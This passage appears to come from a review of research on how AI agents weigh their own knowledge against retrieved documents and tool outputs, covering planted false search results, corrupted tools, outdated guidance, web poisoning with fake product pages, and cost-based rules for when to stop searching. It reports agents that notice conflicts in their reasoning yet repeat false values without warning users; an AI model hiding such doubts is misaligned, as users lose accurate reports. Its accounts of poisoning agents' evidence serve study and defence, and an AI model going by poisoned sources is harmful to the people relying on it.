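This is a straight line in f. No fixed rule can score above the curve of best possible scores for each f, and a rule that is best at one value of f usually falls below the curve at others.

The researchers tested thirteen existing methods on questions for which they supplied either a right or a wrong set of facts, scoring each method by the percentage of answers it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. With the model Qwen3.5 35B, methods that follow the documents scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. A typical method of this kind, scoring 70 with right facts and −65 with wrong ones, would average 56.5 if 90% of documents were right, but −24.5 if only 30% were. The model on its own answered 43.4% of questions right and 44.6% wrong, a score of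 −1.2 whatever the documents contain. None of the thirteen methods did well with both kinds of document.

The size of a disagreement between a model and a document does not show which one is wrong. This is a problem for AdaCAD, a method that pushes the answer more strongly toward the document the more the document changes the model's predictions. When the document was wrong, AdaCAD's measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on questions it couldn't. On the questions it could answer, a wrong document led to a wrong answer 20% of the time without AdaCAD and 70% of the time with it.

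Pham Van and Tran's alternative keeps evidence about the model's memory separate from evidence about the document. Before answering, the model writes down what it knows about each fact several times, and a small trained program estimates how far to trust each note. The system then combines these estimates with a figure for how often documents are right. When the document was wrong but the model could answer the question by itself, the notes raised the share of right answers from 8% to 67% for Qwen3.5 and from 12% to 32% for Llama. Given the true share of right documents, the full system roughly matched or beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. However, an agent on the open web seldom has that figure, and the gains disappeared where the model had no relevant knowledge of its own.

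### From clinging to deferring

Early experiments mostly found that models relied on memory over the source. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) first formally defined the problem in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but when asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". A model trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, and larger models relied on memory more than smaller ones.

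In later experiments, models mostly followed the text instead. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the 2021 study, in which models answered from memory in 47% of cases, with a later one in which they followed the text in 96%. It attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence, because the 2021 study swapped names in its passages, which made them clumsy, while the later study used fluent ones.

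In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often the same models trusted a wrong document over a correct memory, and how often they kept a wrong memory despite a correct document. Both tests are needed because a model could get a perfect score on a test with only false documents by ignoring every document. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. When memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, all six models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases.

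The models did respond to the two quantities in the formula. They followed a document less often when its value was far from their own answer, which suggests a low A, and more often when they were unsure of that answer, which suggests a low p. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of one drug was 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave the true figure, 30 mg, and one that gave 45 mg, but rejected one that gave 300 mg.

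### Fourteen models and three corrupted tools

In these experiments, the researchers handed the model a document. An agent chooses its own searches and can check what it finds, so it might do better. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this in September 2026 with 14 models and three tools, whose returns they secretly altered:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results so that they stated a false but plausible answer, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
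- **Sub-agent.** The agents summarized papers and novels with the help of another AI system, which sent them a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers replaced one main claim. One summary, for example, described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running programs. The researchers made every number in the output between 1% and 100% too large, or too small by the same factor, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

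The adoption rate is how often an agent repeated the false value in its final answer after seeing it. The override rate is the same measure, but counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
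| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false output from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 5% of the false calculations but 68% of the false search results. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, yet gave the tool's false answer to 60% of those it could solve. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a search.

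Stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 search questions, about half of the false answers got through:

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These samples are too small to rank the four. The override rate for Claude Sonnet 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. Newer models have also come out since.

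### When following a false tool is reasonable

A model with good judgment can still have a high adoption rate. Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time and a model is right 55% of the time. By the formula, the tool is right in 94% of their disagreements, so the model should follow it nearly every time. A model that did this would have an adoption rate close to 100% in the study, because every altered result was false. Searching again could not reveal the error, because the researchers rewrote the results of each new search to give the same false answer.

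The same argument applies to the 92% override rate the study found when agents used a sub-agent's report to answer questions about a long document. The agents had not seen the document, and without the report they answered only 40% of the four-option questions correctly, so they had little reason to doubt the report.

Agents' responses to obviously wrong results are better evidence of overreliance. When the content itself shows that something has gone wrong, the source's average reliability is no longer the right value for A. Yet agents repeated completely unrelated search answers, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of cases. They also adopted 14.7% of the calculations with the wrong sign, although they could have checked the sign of a product without calculating it.

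Whether information comes from a tool or a user also affects the models more than it should. Six of the models adopted 40% of the false calculations when they came from the code executor, but only 2% when a user stated the same number. Some difference makes sense, because calculators are usually more reliable than people at arithmetic and the agents were instructed to use the tool. But these models could have worked out most of the answers themselves in either case. The difference was small for web search.

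Tools that fail visibly cause less trouble. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. They also reported problems in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so the 59% figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026), researchers reversed the conclusion stated in a music tool's output, and every model followed the reversed conclusion, even when it could also listen to the recording.

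### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents often notice the conflict and repeat the false value anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote just before giving answers with a false calculation. Qwen3 235B's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of these cases and included the correct value in 64%. For the smaller Qwen3 30B, the figures were 88% and 73%. Yet the larger model warned the user in only 7% of cases, and the smaller one never did. Across all models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation carried a warning, and most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer.

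The companies behind GPT and Gemini release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the lower figures for these models may reflect what the summaries leave out. Written reasoning may also have little effect on the answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that models resisted false documents better when they had to state the document's claim and their own belief separately. But tampering with this written comparison changed the final answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than those of Claude models, which suggests Claude's answers depended less on it.

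### What the remedies achieve

Yang and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy. The easiest to apply was an added instruction. They told six models to check tool results against their own knowledge ("compare"), to make further tool calls when something conflicted ("verify"), or to report conflicts to the user ("disclose").

| Instruction | Adoption: search | Sub-agent | Code executor | Accuracy with correct search results |
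|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

"Compare" reduced adoption the most for search and sub-agents, but it also led models to reject true information. With correct search results, this lowered Qwen3 30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" did not reduce accuracy in this way on average. It might work better outside the experiment, where a second search can find a page that disagrees with the first.

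Reliability labels had a smaller effect. The researchers attached a label to each false search result and told the models to take it into account. The models adopted the false result 70.3% of the time when the label was "low" and 74.9% when it was "high". With numerical labels, they adopted it 71.5% of the time at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. On a yes-or-no question, a model with no knowledge of its own should believe a 0.10 source 10% of the time and a 0.95 source 95% of the time, but adoption rose by only about two points. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no clear effect. A developer with good reliability estimates would therefore probably do better to filter or rank the results before the model reads them.

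Further training did not solve the problem either. The best result came from training Qwen3 30B on pairs of replies to prefer the one that resisted the false return. This lowered its adoption of false returns from 83.1% to 78.4%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct returns from 92.8% to 91.1%. Training on recorded runs, some of which showed a model resisting false returns, raised GPT-OSS 20B's adoption from 68.8% to 78.6%. Rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning helped one model slightly and made two slightly worse. The training sets held only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might do better.

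The fourth remedy changes the model's internal activity. In three models, a simple classifier could use this activity after a calculation to tell correct tool results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models often went on to repeat the false ones. The researchers averaged the activity after false results, subtracted the average after correct ones, and added the difference to the model's activity while it wrote its answer, as if to signal that something was wrong. Adding a small amount made Qwen3 30B more accurate when the tool's results were false, without reducing its accuracy when they were correct. The other two models adopted fewer false values but were not much more accurate. Adding a large amount lowered the accuracy of all three models even when the tool was right.

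Making the check compulsory looks more promising. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematical problems, each with a false tool result. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and to 82% for Sonnet. When the software made the agents reconsider every answer before submitting it, both returned to 100%. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, mainly because the agents seldom checked. They called an available reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials. The compulsory check also led each model to doubt a correct result once in 31 problems, but neither changed its final answer.

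These conditions were easier than Yang and colleagues'. Only one tool call per problem returned a false result, so an agent that repeated the call got the true one. This happened in 11 of 55 trials with the compulsory check. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool. An error that the tool returned every time on a hard problem would be much harder to catch.

### Genuine documents that have expired

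A document that no one has tampered with can still mislead a model if it is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 official recommendations and rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had since been reversed. When shown a single outdated document, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without one. Four open models that were told to follow the document abandoned between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the subject. They followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they used documents readily but could not tell which ones were out of date.

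The researchers showed models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the reversal, but the answers hardly changed. When they also stated in the prompt when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B gave the appropriate answer for both dates in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in at least 47. Publishers could therefore help agents by marking old guidance as withdrawn, as well as dating it.

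"Trust the newest document" is another fixed rule that fails. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that it works well on earlier tests because nearly all the misleading documents in them are older than the right one. On the web, a newer page may answer a slightly different question, such as one about a single country instead of the world, or may republish an old claim under a new date. GPT-5.4, the best of 13 models with web search, correctly answered only 70% of the paper's questions about fast-changing facts. The strongest models failed mainly because conflicting documents misled them after they had found the right evidence.

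Memory can also affect how a model resolves conflicts between documents. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on stored notes that contained both an old fact and its replacement. Whenever adding the old note turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model chose the obsolete value. That value often matched what the model had learned in training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the old note from that of memory.

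### Models that ignore true information

Models still make the opposite error of ignoring correct information, though usually less often. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to solve mathematical problems by writing and running code. In at least 15% of their wrong answers, the code had returned the correct result and the model had ignored it. In one case, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

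This does not necessarily contradict the high adoption rates for code in the September study, because the two measure different things. Xu and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, so their figure does not show how often models ignore correct output overall. The models also had some reason to doubt the results, since they wrote the code themselves for hard problems, and a program can run without errors but solve the wrong problem. The researchers' remedy uses the model's confidence while it writes the code. If the average probability of its chosen symbols is high, they add an instruction to accept the result. Otherwise, they instruct the model to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

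Search agents can also repeat an old fact when they could look up the new one. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. Such failures were uncommon, and Luna answered 93.5% of direct questions correctly with its own search tool.

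Much of this apparent stubbornness comes from models not reading the source, partly because they stop searching too early. Across seven model setups, 6.4% of answers based only on the short extracts in search results were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page itself, but none when the page was already in its context.

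Smaller models sometimes endorsed the old fact even with the page in their context. Qwen3 8B did so for 8 of 49 outdated claims. Walters and colleagues traced which football club the model favored at each stage of its computation. In the failures, it favored the player's new club for a while, then switched to the old one in the last stages. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a similar conflict between remembered facts, with no document involved. Some models had learned both an old fact and its replacement but gave the old one by default. Changing their internal activity at a single stage switched 72% to 85% of these answers to the newer fact, so the model may not need a document for such questions.

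## How much evidence is enough to stop searching

An agent that stops at the first search summary may miss the page that would have corrected it, but one that keeps looking spends time and money on every extra search. How much evidence it needs depends on what it stands to gain or lose by acting.

### When the evidence is good enough to act

Let the purchasing agent gain G by buying a sound bearing, lose L by buying a bad one, and come out even if it buys nothing. If p is the probability that the bearing is sound, then

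expected value of buying = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Buying is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, the threshold is 900/1,000, or 0.9, so an agent that is 80% sure should not buy. For a box of printer paper that the supplier will take back, the loss may be only 10. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 0.09, and the agent can order on weak evidence.

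Doing nothing also has a cost if an aircraft stands idle without the part. If that cost is D, the threshold falls to (L − D) ÷ (G + L), which is 0.8 when D = 100.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated. An agent that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.4 × 900 − 0.6 × 100 = 300 per purchase.

### What one more check is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best decision with a piece of evidence, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the bearing is sound. Buying now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, so its best decision is to buy nothing, which is worth 0. An independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time, on sound and bad bearings alike, offers to test the bearing. There are three possible outcomes:

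- The bearing is sound and passes, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- The bearing is bad and passes, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- The bearing fails, with probability 0.26.

If the bearing passes the test, the probability that it is sound is 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and the agent should buy it. If it fails, the probability that it is faulty is 31%, and the agent should not buy it. The expected value with the test is therefore 0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 54. Without the test it was 0, so the test is worth 54, and the agent should buy the test at a price of 5.

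A laboratory that merely copies the first source's verdict is worth nothing, because the probability stays at 80%. Even partial copying can make the test worthless. If the laboratory copies half the time and tests the bearing the other half, a pass raises the probability only to 87%, which is still below the threshold. The agent would pay for the test and then not buy the bearing, whatever the result.

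A test has value only if its result could change the decision. The table shows the value of the independent test at different starting points.

| Probability that the bearing is sound | Best value without the test | Best value with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| 90% | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 95% | 50 | 81 | 31 |
| 99% | 90 | 90 | 0 |

At 99%, the agent would buy whatever the test result, since even a fail leaves the probability at 92%. At 40%, a pass raises it only to 86%, and the agent wouldn't buy even then. But an agent that looks just one test ahead would give up too soon at 40%, even though two independent passes would raise the probability to 98%. Ordering one test, and a second if the bearing passes, is worth 27 and costs 7.10 on average at 5 per test. The statistician Abraham Wald published a general method for such plans in 1945. In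 his sequential tests, one keeps collecting evidence until the odds cross an upper or lower limit.

### Whether models buy evidence when it is worth the price

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) offered four models a similar choice. Each model could launch a system, such as a fraud detector, straight away or request a safety report first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned nothing. Requesting the report reduced the score by 0, 10, 30 or 60 points.

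If every problem would make the launch fail, the report is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model that maximized its points would not give up 30 or 60 points for the report at 10%, but would give up any of the four amounts at 70%.

Price affected how often the models asked for the report, but the probability of a problem had little effect. Raising that probability from 10% to 70% increased GPT-5.5's rate of asking from 60% to 74%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 60% to 81% and o3's from 40% to 53%. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always asked. Greater severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect, raising o3's rate from 15% to 89%. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a negligible problem may not ruin a launch. But almost all of the models' written explanations described weighing expected values, and doing so would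 have given the probability much more weight.

### One false article at the top of the results

Tafveez told the models that a problem might exist, but on the web an agent has to notice for itself that it needs more evidence. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with four invented worlds. GPT-5 wrote 15,476 articles on 77 websites about laws, companies and studies that do not exist, so that agents could not answer from memory. The researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. Agents answered each question both with a normal search engine and with a single false article placed first in the results of their first search. All the true articles remained available, and agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

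| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, one false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The false article hardly made the agents search more. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it. The agents' stated confidence also stayed high. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave $2.5 million, while the false one gave $8.7 million and cited a made-up study. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. A purchasing agent that was right 18.2% of the time and acted on every answer would lose 718 per purchase at the stakes above.

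Longer searches would not have prevented every failure. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles on the fine, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

People did much better. Using the same search tool on 50 of the questions, they got 98% right with normal search and 93% with the false article. The questions were therefore answerable, but the comparison is rough because all 50 came from one world, and people answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier.

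### A false summary against true records

*DRNoise* (July 2026), a benchmark, repeats the experiment with newer models and answers that are harder to work out. In each of its 100 tasks, no single document states the correct answer, but either of two chains of records leads to it. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and arrival times to reach the answer, Brindle Components. In the second version of the task, the researchers added one document, a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

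| Model | Correct without the summary | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model solved without the summary. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for these four models. A fifth, Qwen3 32B, solved only 13% of the tasks without the summary, so its accuracy could fall by at most 13 points. The size of the drop also depended somewhat on the software around the model. In MiroFlow, an open-source research agent, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 48 points, from 70% to 22%, though this figure comes from a single run.

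Here the agent searched less when the false document was present. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.1 searches to 4.5, and the share of runs in which it found a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. It still found at least one true record every time. In one run, it learned that a shipment from the supplier named in the false summary had been due at 11:30 and had arrived at 12:06. This ruled that supplier out, but the agent named it anyway.

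The researchers then tried to help GPT-5.4, starting from a run in which it got 12 tasks right with the summary present.

| Change | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Instruction to verify the answer and keep searching | 28 |
| Instruction to check any summary against the records | 67 |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 |
| A report that states the true answer replaces one chain | 63 |
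| All the records supplied without a search | 91 |

The general instruction helped a little. The two specific instructions helped far more, but they also warned the model about summaries, and a developer could give that warning only by knowing in advance what form the falsehood would take. The last row shows that GPT-5.4 can usually work out the answer when given all the records, so most of its failures began with the search.

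### How small chances of stopping add up

*DRNoise* also includes a mathematical model of this failure. Suppose an agent has seen a false claim and needs to get through m stages of evidence to refute it. At each stage it stops with probability s and gives the false answer. Otherwise it searches again, and the search takes it to the next stage with probability p. With no limit on the number of searches, it reaches the refutation with probability

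((1 − s) × p ÷ (s + (1 − s) × p))^m

If every search makes progress, p is 1 and this simplifies to (1 − s)^m. The paper's corollary concerns an agent that always answers correctly once it has seen the refutation, and always solves the task when there is no false claim. Its chance of giving the false answer is still

1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent stops with probability 0.3 at each of three stages, it reaches the refutation with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. It therefore gives the false answer 66% of the time, although it never errs after seeing the refutation.

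| Chance of stopping at each stage | 1 stage | 3 stages | 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% |

To be right 90% of the time over three stages, as the bearing purchase requires, the agent can have no more than about a 3.5% chance of stopping early at each stage. If only half of its searches make progress, the 66% chance of stopping early somewhere in the three stages rises to 84%, because each wasted search gives it another chance to stop. A larger search budget does not help, because the agent stops before using it up.

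This is a worst case because it assumes that an agent which stops early always repeats the false claim. A real agent might decline to answer or happen to know the truth. The researchers did not estimate s for any real model. The corollary also assumes that an agent never fails after seeing the refutation, but GPT-5.4 did so in the run with the late shipment. If an agent also errs 20% of the time after seeing the refutation, the 66% becomes 73%.

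### Searching on for nothing

Agents also search for too long. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that could break without warning and return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When asked, the agents called such results useless at least 97% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Otherwise, they mostly kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

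Telling agents their budget or the price of each search did not make them base the decision to stop on the evidence they had found. Small open models that knew their budget answered on the last permitted action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to sixteen actions, these models used nearly all of it but got no more answers right. Stating a price for each search made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer almost every question, whatever it had found.

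A fixed rule in the surrounding software worked better. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software forced it to answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50% to 60%, averaged over tools that worked, broke or recovered. Claude Sonnet 5 already stopped more sensibly without the rule, and its overall gain of two percentage points could be due to chance. The limit of five suited the main tests, where broken tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. With a tool that takes longer to recover, the agent could be forced to answer just before the tool works again.

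Answering from memory is a poor last resort when a mistake carries a penalty of 900, so the agent could ask a person instead. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives how many searches should fail before an agent asks, which depends on how disruptive the interruption is. If it is only slightly disruptive, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

Stopping too early and stopping too late may have a common cause. Agents seem to stop when they find something that looks like an answer, as in the *EchoSpec* experiments, and to continue when they don't. They don't seem to consider how likely the answer is to be right or what another search could change. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a related result from the SeekBench test, where search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

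### Poor evidence that nobody planted

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions for which an ordinary Google search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Its hardest set has 111 questions that GPT-4.1 and several similar models failed on every attempt. GPT-5 answered 43.2% of these correctly with search and 15.3% without it.

Search did not help every model. On a larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when the researchers pasted search results into its prompt. Its accuracy fell most on questions about settled facts, which it had often answered correctly from memory. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. On the hardest set, o3 scored 11.7% at low reasoning effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high. Search may add little on easier questions. In *WildSEEK* (2026), turning search on hardly changed the factual accuracy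 of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People found Pham and colleagues' questions hard too. On a sample of 50, five researchers with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8%, though the best of them reached 64%. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28%. People's lead over the models was much smaller than in *Synthetic Web*, where the truth was on several pages and only one page contradicted it.

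In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. This let them lower one quality of the documents at a time: how trustworthy the source looked, whether the text was relevant, or whether it was true. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions, with a limit of 100 tool calls per question.

Several small open agents ignored even blatant signs of a bad source. Search-R1, for example, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly whether the documents appeared to come from reputable sites or from known fake ones. This did no harm because the documents were true in both cases, but it suggests that the agent would have relied on false ones just as readily.

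The systems also failed in different ways when every document was irrelevant. Search-R1's share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano more often reported that they could not answer or, at high reasoning effort, searched until they reached the limit. False documents misled agents more than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions when all documents were irrelevant and to 59.1% when all were false.

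Rousseau and colleagues also proposed a score that can give credit for "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining to answer earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that look trustworthy multiplied by the share that are relevant and the share that are true. An agent that is right with probability p should answer only if p is above 1 − ρ, which is another action threshold. When document quality fell from 100% to 0%, GPT-5 nano at medium effort dropped from 83% to 41% correct, but its score stayed at about 0.84. Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 to 0.37.

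The measure does not penalize wasted calls, because an agent that uses all 100 earns the same credit as one that declines early. Accuracy can also be misleading in such tests. Given only false documents, GPT-5 mini still correctly answered 60% of the questions in HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, evidently from memory. In the other set, which asks about obscure facts, performance fell almost to zero.

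### Does one perfect falsehood exaggerate the risk?

*Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise* both test agents under conditions that favor the false claim. It answers the exact question, the agent always finds it, and in *DRNoise* no honest page states the truth outright. Adding one report that plainly stated the truth raised GPT-5.4's correct answers from 12 to 63. GPT-5.4 switched to the false claim on 84% of solved tasks when the claim was presented as a trade review, and on 54% when it was presented as an anonymous forum post. On most everyday questions, the truth is easier to find and false claims are less polished than in these tests.

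Milder disturbances do less damage. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), researchers added true documents that answered a similar but different question, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The loss depended heavily on whether the agent opened these documents. On one benchmark, Tongyi Deep Research opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and lost 17.3 points, while Gemini 3 Flash opened one in only 2 runs and lost 3.3 points.

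The objection is right about averages, and the value of information shows how much this matters. At the stakes above, turning a good purchase into a bad one costs 1,000, the lost gain of 100 plus the loss of 900. If a falsehood as effective as the one in *DRNoise* affects one purchase in 1,000 and turns 66% of those from good to bad, the average loss is 0.66 per purchase. Paying 5 to check every purchase would then be a waste, even if the check caught every falsehood. If the falsehood affects one purchase in 100, the average loss is 6.6, and a check that catches every falsehood pays for itself. The break-even point is about one in 130, but neither benchmark measures how often such falsehoods occur.

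False information is unlikely to be spread evenly across questions, because a manipulator will choose those on which a wrong answer makes money. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews and rankings of it. Several chatbots then recommended it among their top choices. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tests a similar threat under more realistic conditions. The researchers mixed 770 fake pages promoting invented brands into 72,039 real ones, about 1% of the total, and let ten agents choose their own searches and pages for 120 shopping questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an agent that had seen a fake page then recommended the brand.

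| Model | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with fake ratings and certificates | The same, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 18.8 |

These rates include lukewarm endorsements, such as calling a brand worth considering, and exclude questions on which the agent never saw a fake page. They are lower than those in *DRNoise* but still substantial, and the highest are close to the rates at which Yang and colleagues found that strong models adopted false search results.

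In Bi and colleagues' study, agents that had seen a fake page searched for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new, genuine page only about 2% of the time. The cautionary prompt raised this to 17% and added 1.8 tool calls per question, which is little extra work if a mistake would be serious. However, the agents checked equally often for all three levels of sophistication of the fake pages, and still recommended more of the brands with fake ratings and certificates (38.6%) than of those with a bare claim (28.6%). Switching on reasoning helped both models the researchers tried it on. Without the cautionary prompt, it lowered Kimi K3's rate of recommending these brands from 47.8% to 38.1%.

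These experiments do not include the newest models, which search better. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), an October test of long web searches, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.8 for the quality of its answers, compared with 54.2 for GPT-5.4. It made an average of 9.5 searches, compared with 11.2 for GPT-5.4, but read more than twice as much text. Reading more might protect it from a false summary at the top of the results, but *LongSearchEval* does not test this because it contains no planted falsehoods. GPT-5.4 also did well on *DRNoise* before the researchers added a falsehood, solving 82% of the tasks.

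## What happens when an agent acts on false information

An agent that believes a forged certificate for an engine bearing can correct its belief when it finds a better document. But if it has already paid for the bearing and a mechanic has fitted it, correcting the belief is not enough. The agent may also have planned other repairs around the part, recorded it as certified in its notes, and passed that on to the agent that schedules flights.

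An error does less harm if someone notices it in time to reverse it. Suppose the supplier takes back uninstalled bearings for a fee of 30, and the company spots 80% of bad bearings before installation. A bad bearing that it misses still costs 900, so the average loss from a bad bearing is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 900 = 204. With a gain of 100 from a sound bearing, the action threshold is 67%. It would be 90% if the company could never return a bearing, and 23% if it always spotted the fault in time.

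### How errors build up

A long task can fail even when every step is reliable. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred steps are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Real errors are not independent. Some have a common cause. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of misunderstanding its task and getting every step wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step is right 99% of the time, and the whole run is flawless 99% of the time. If the errors were independent, a 100-step run would be flawless only 37% of the time. Errors also cause further errors. Suppose instead that each step is right 99% of the time until the first mistake, but only half the time after it. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is again 37%, but the average number of wrong steps is about 19, compared with 1 if the errors were independent.

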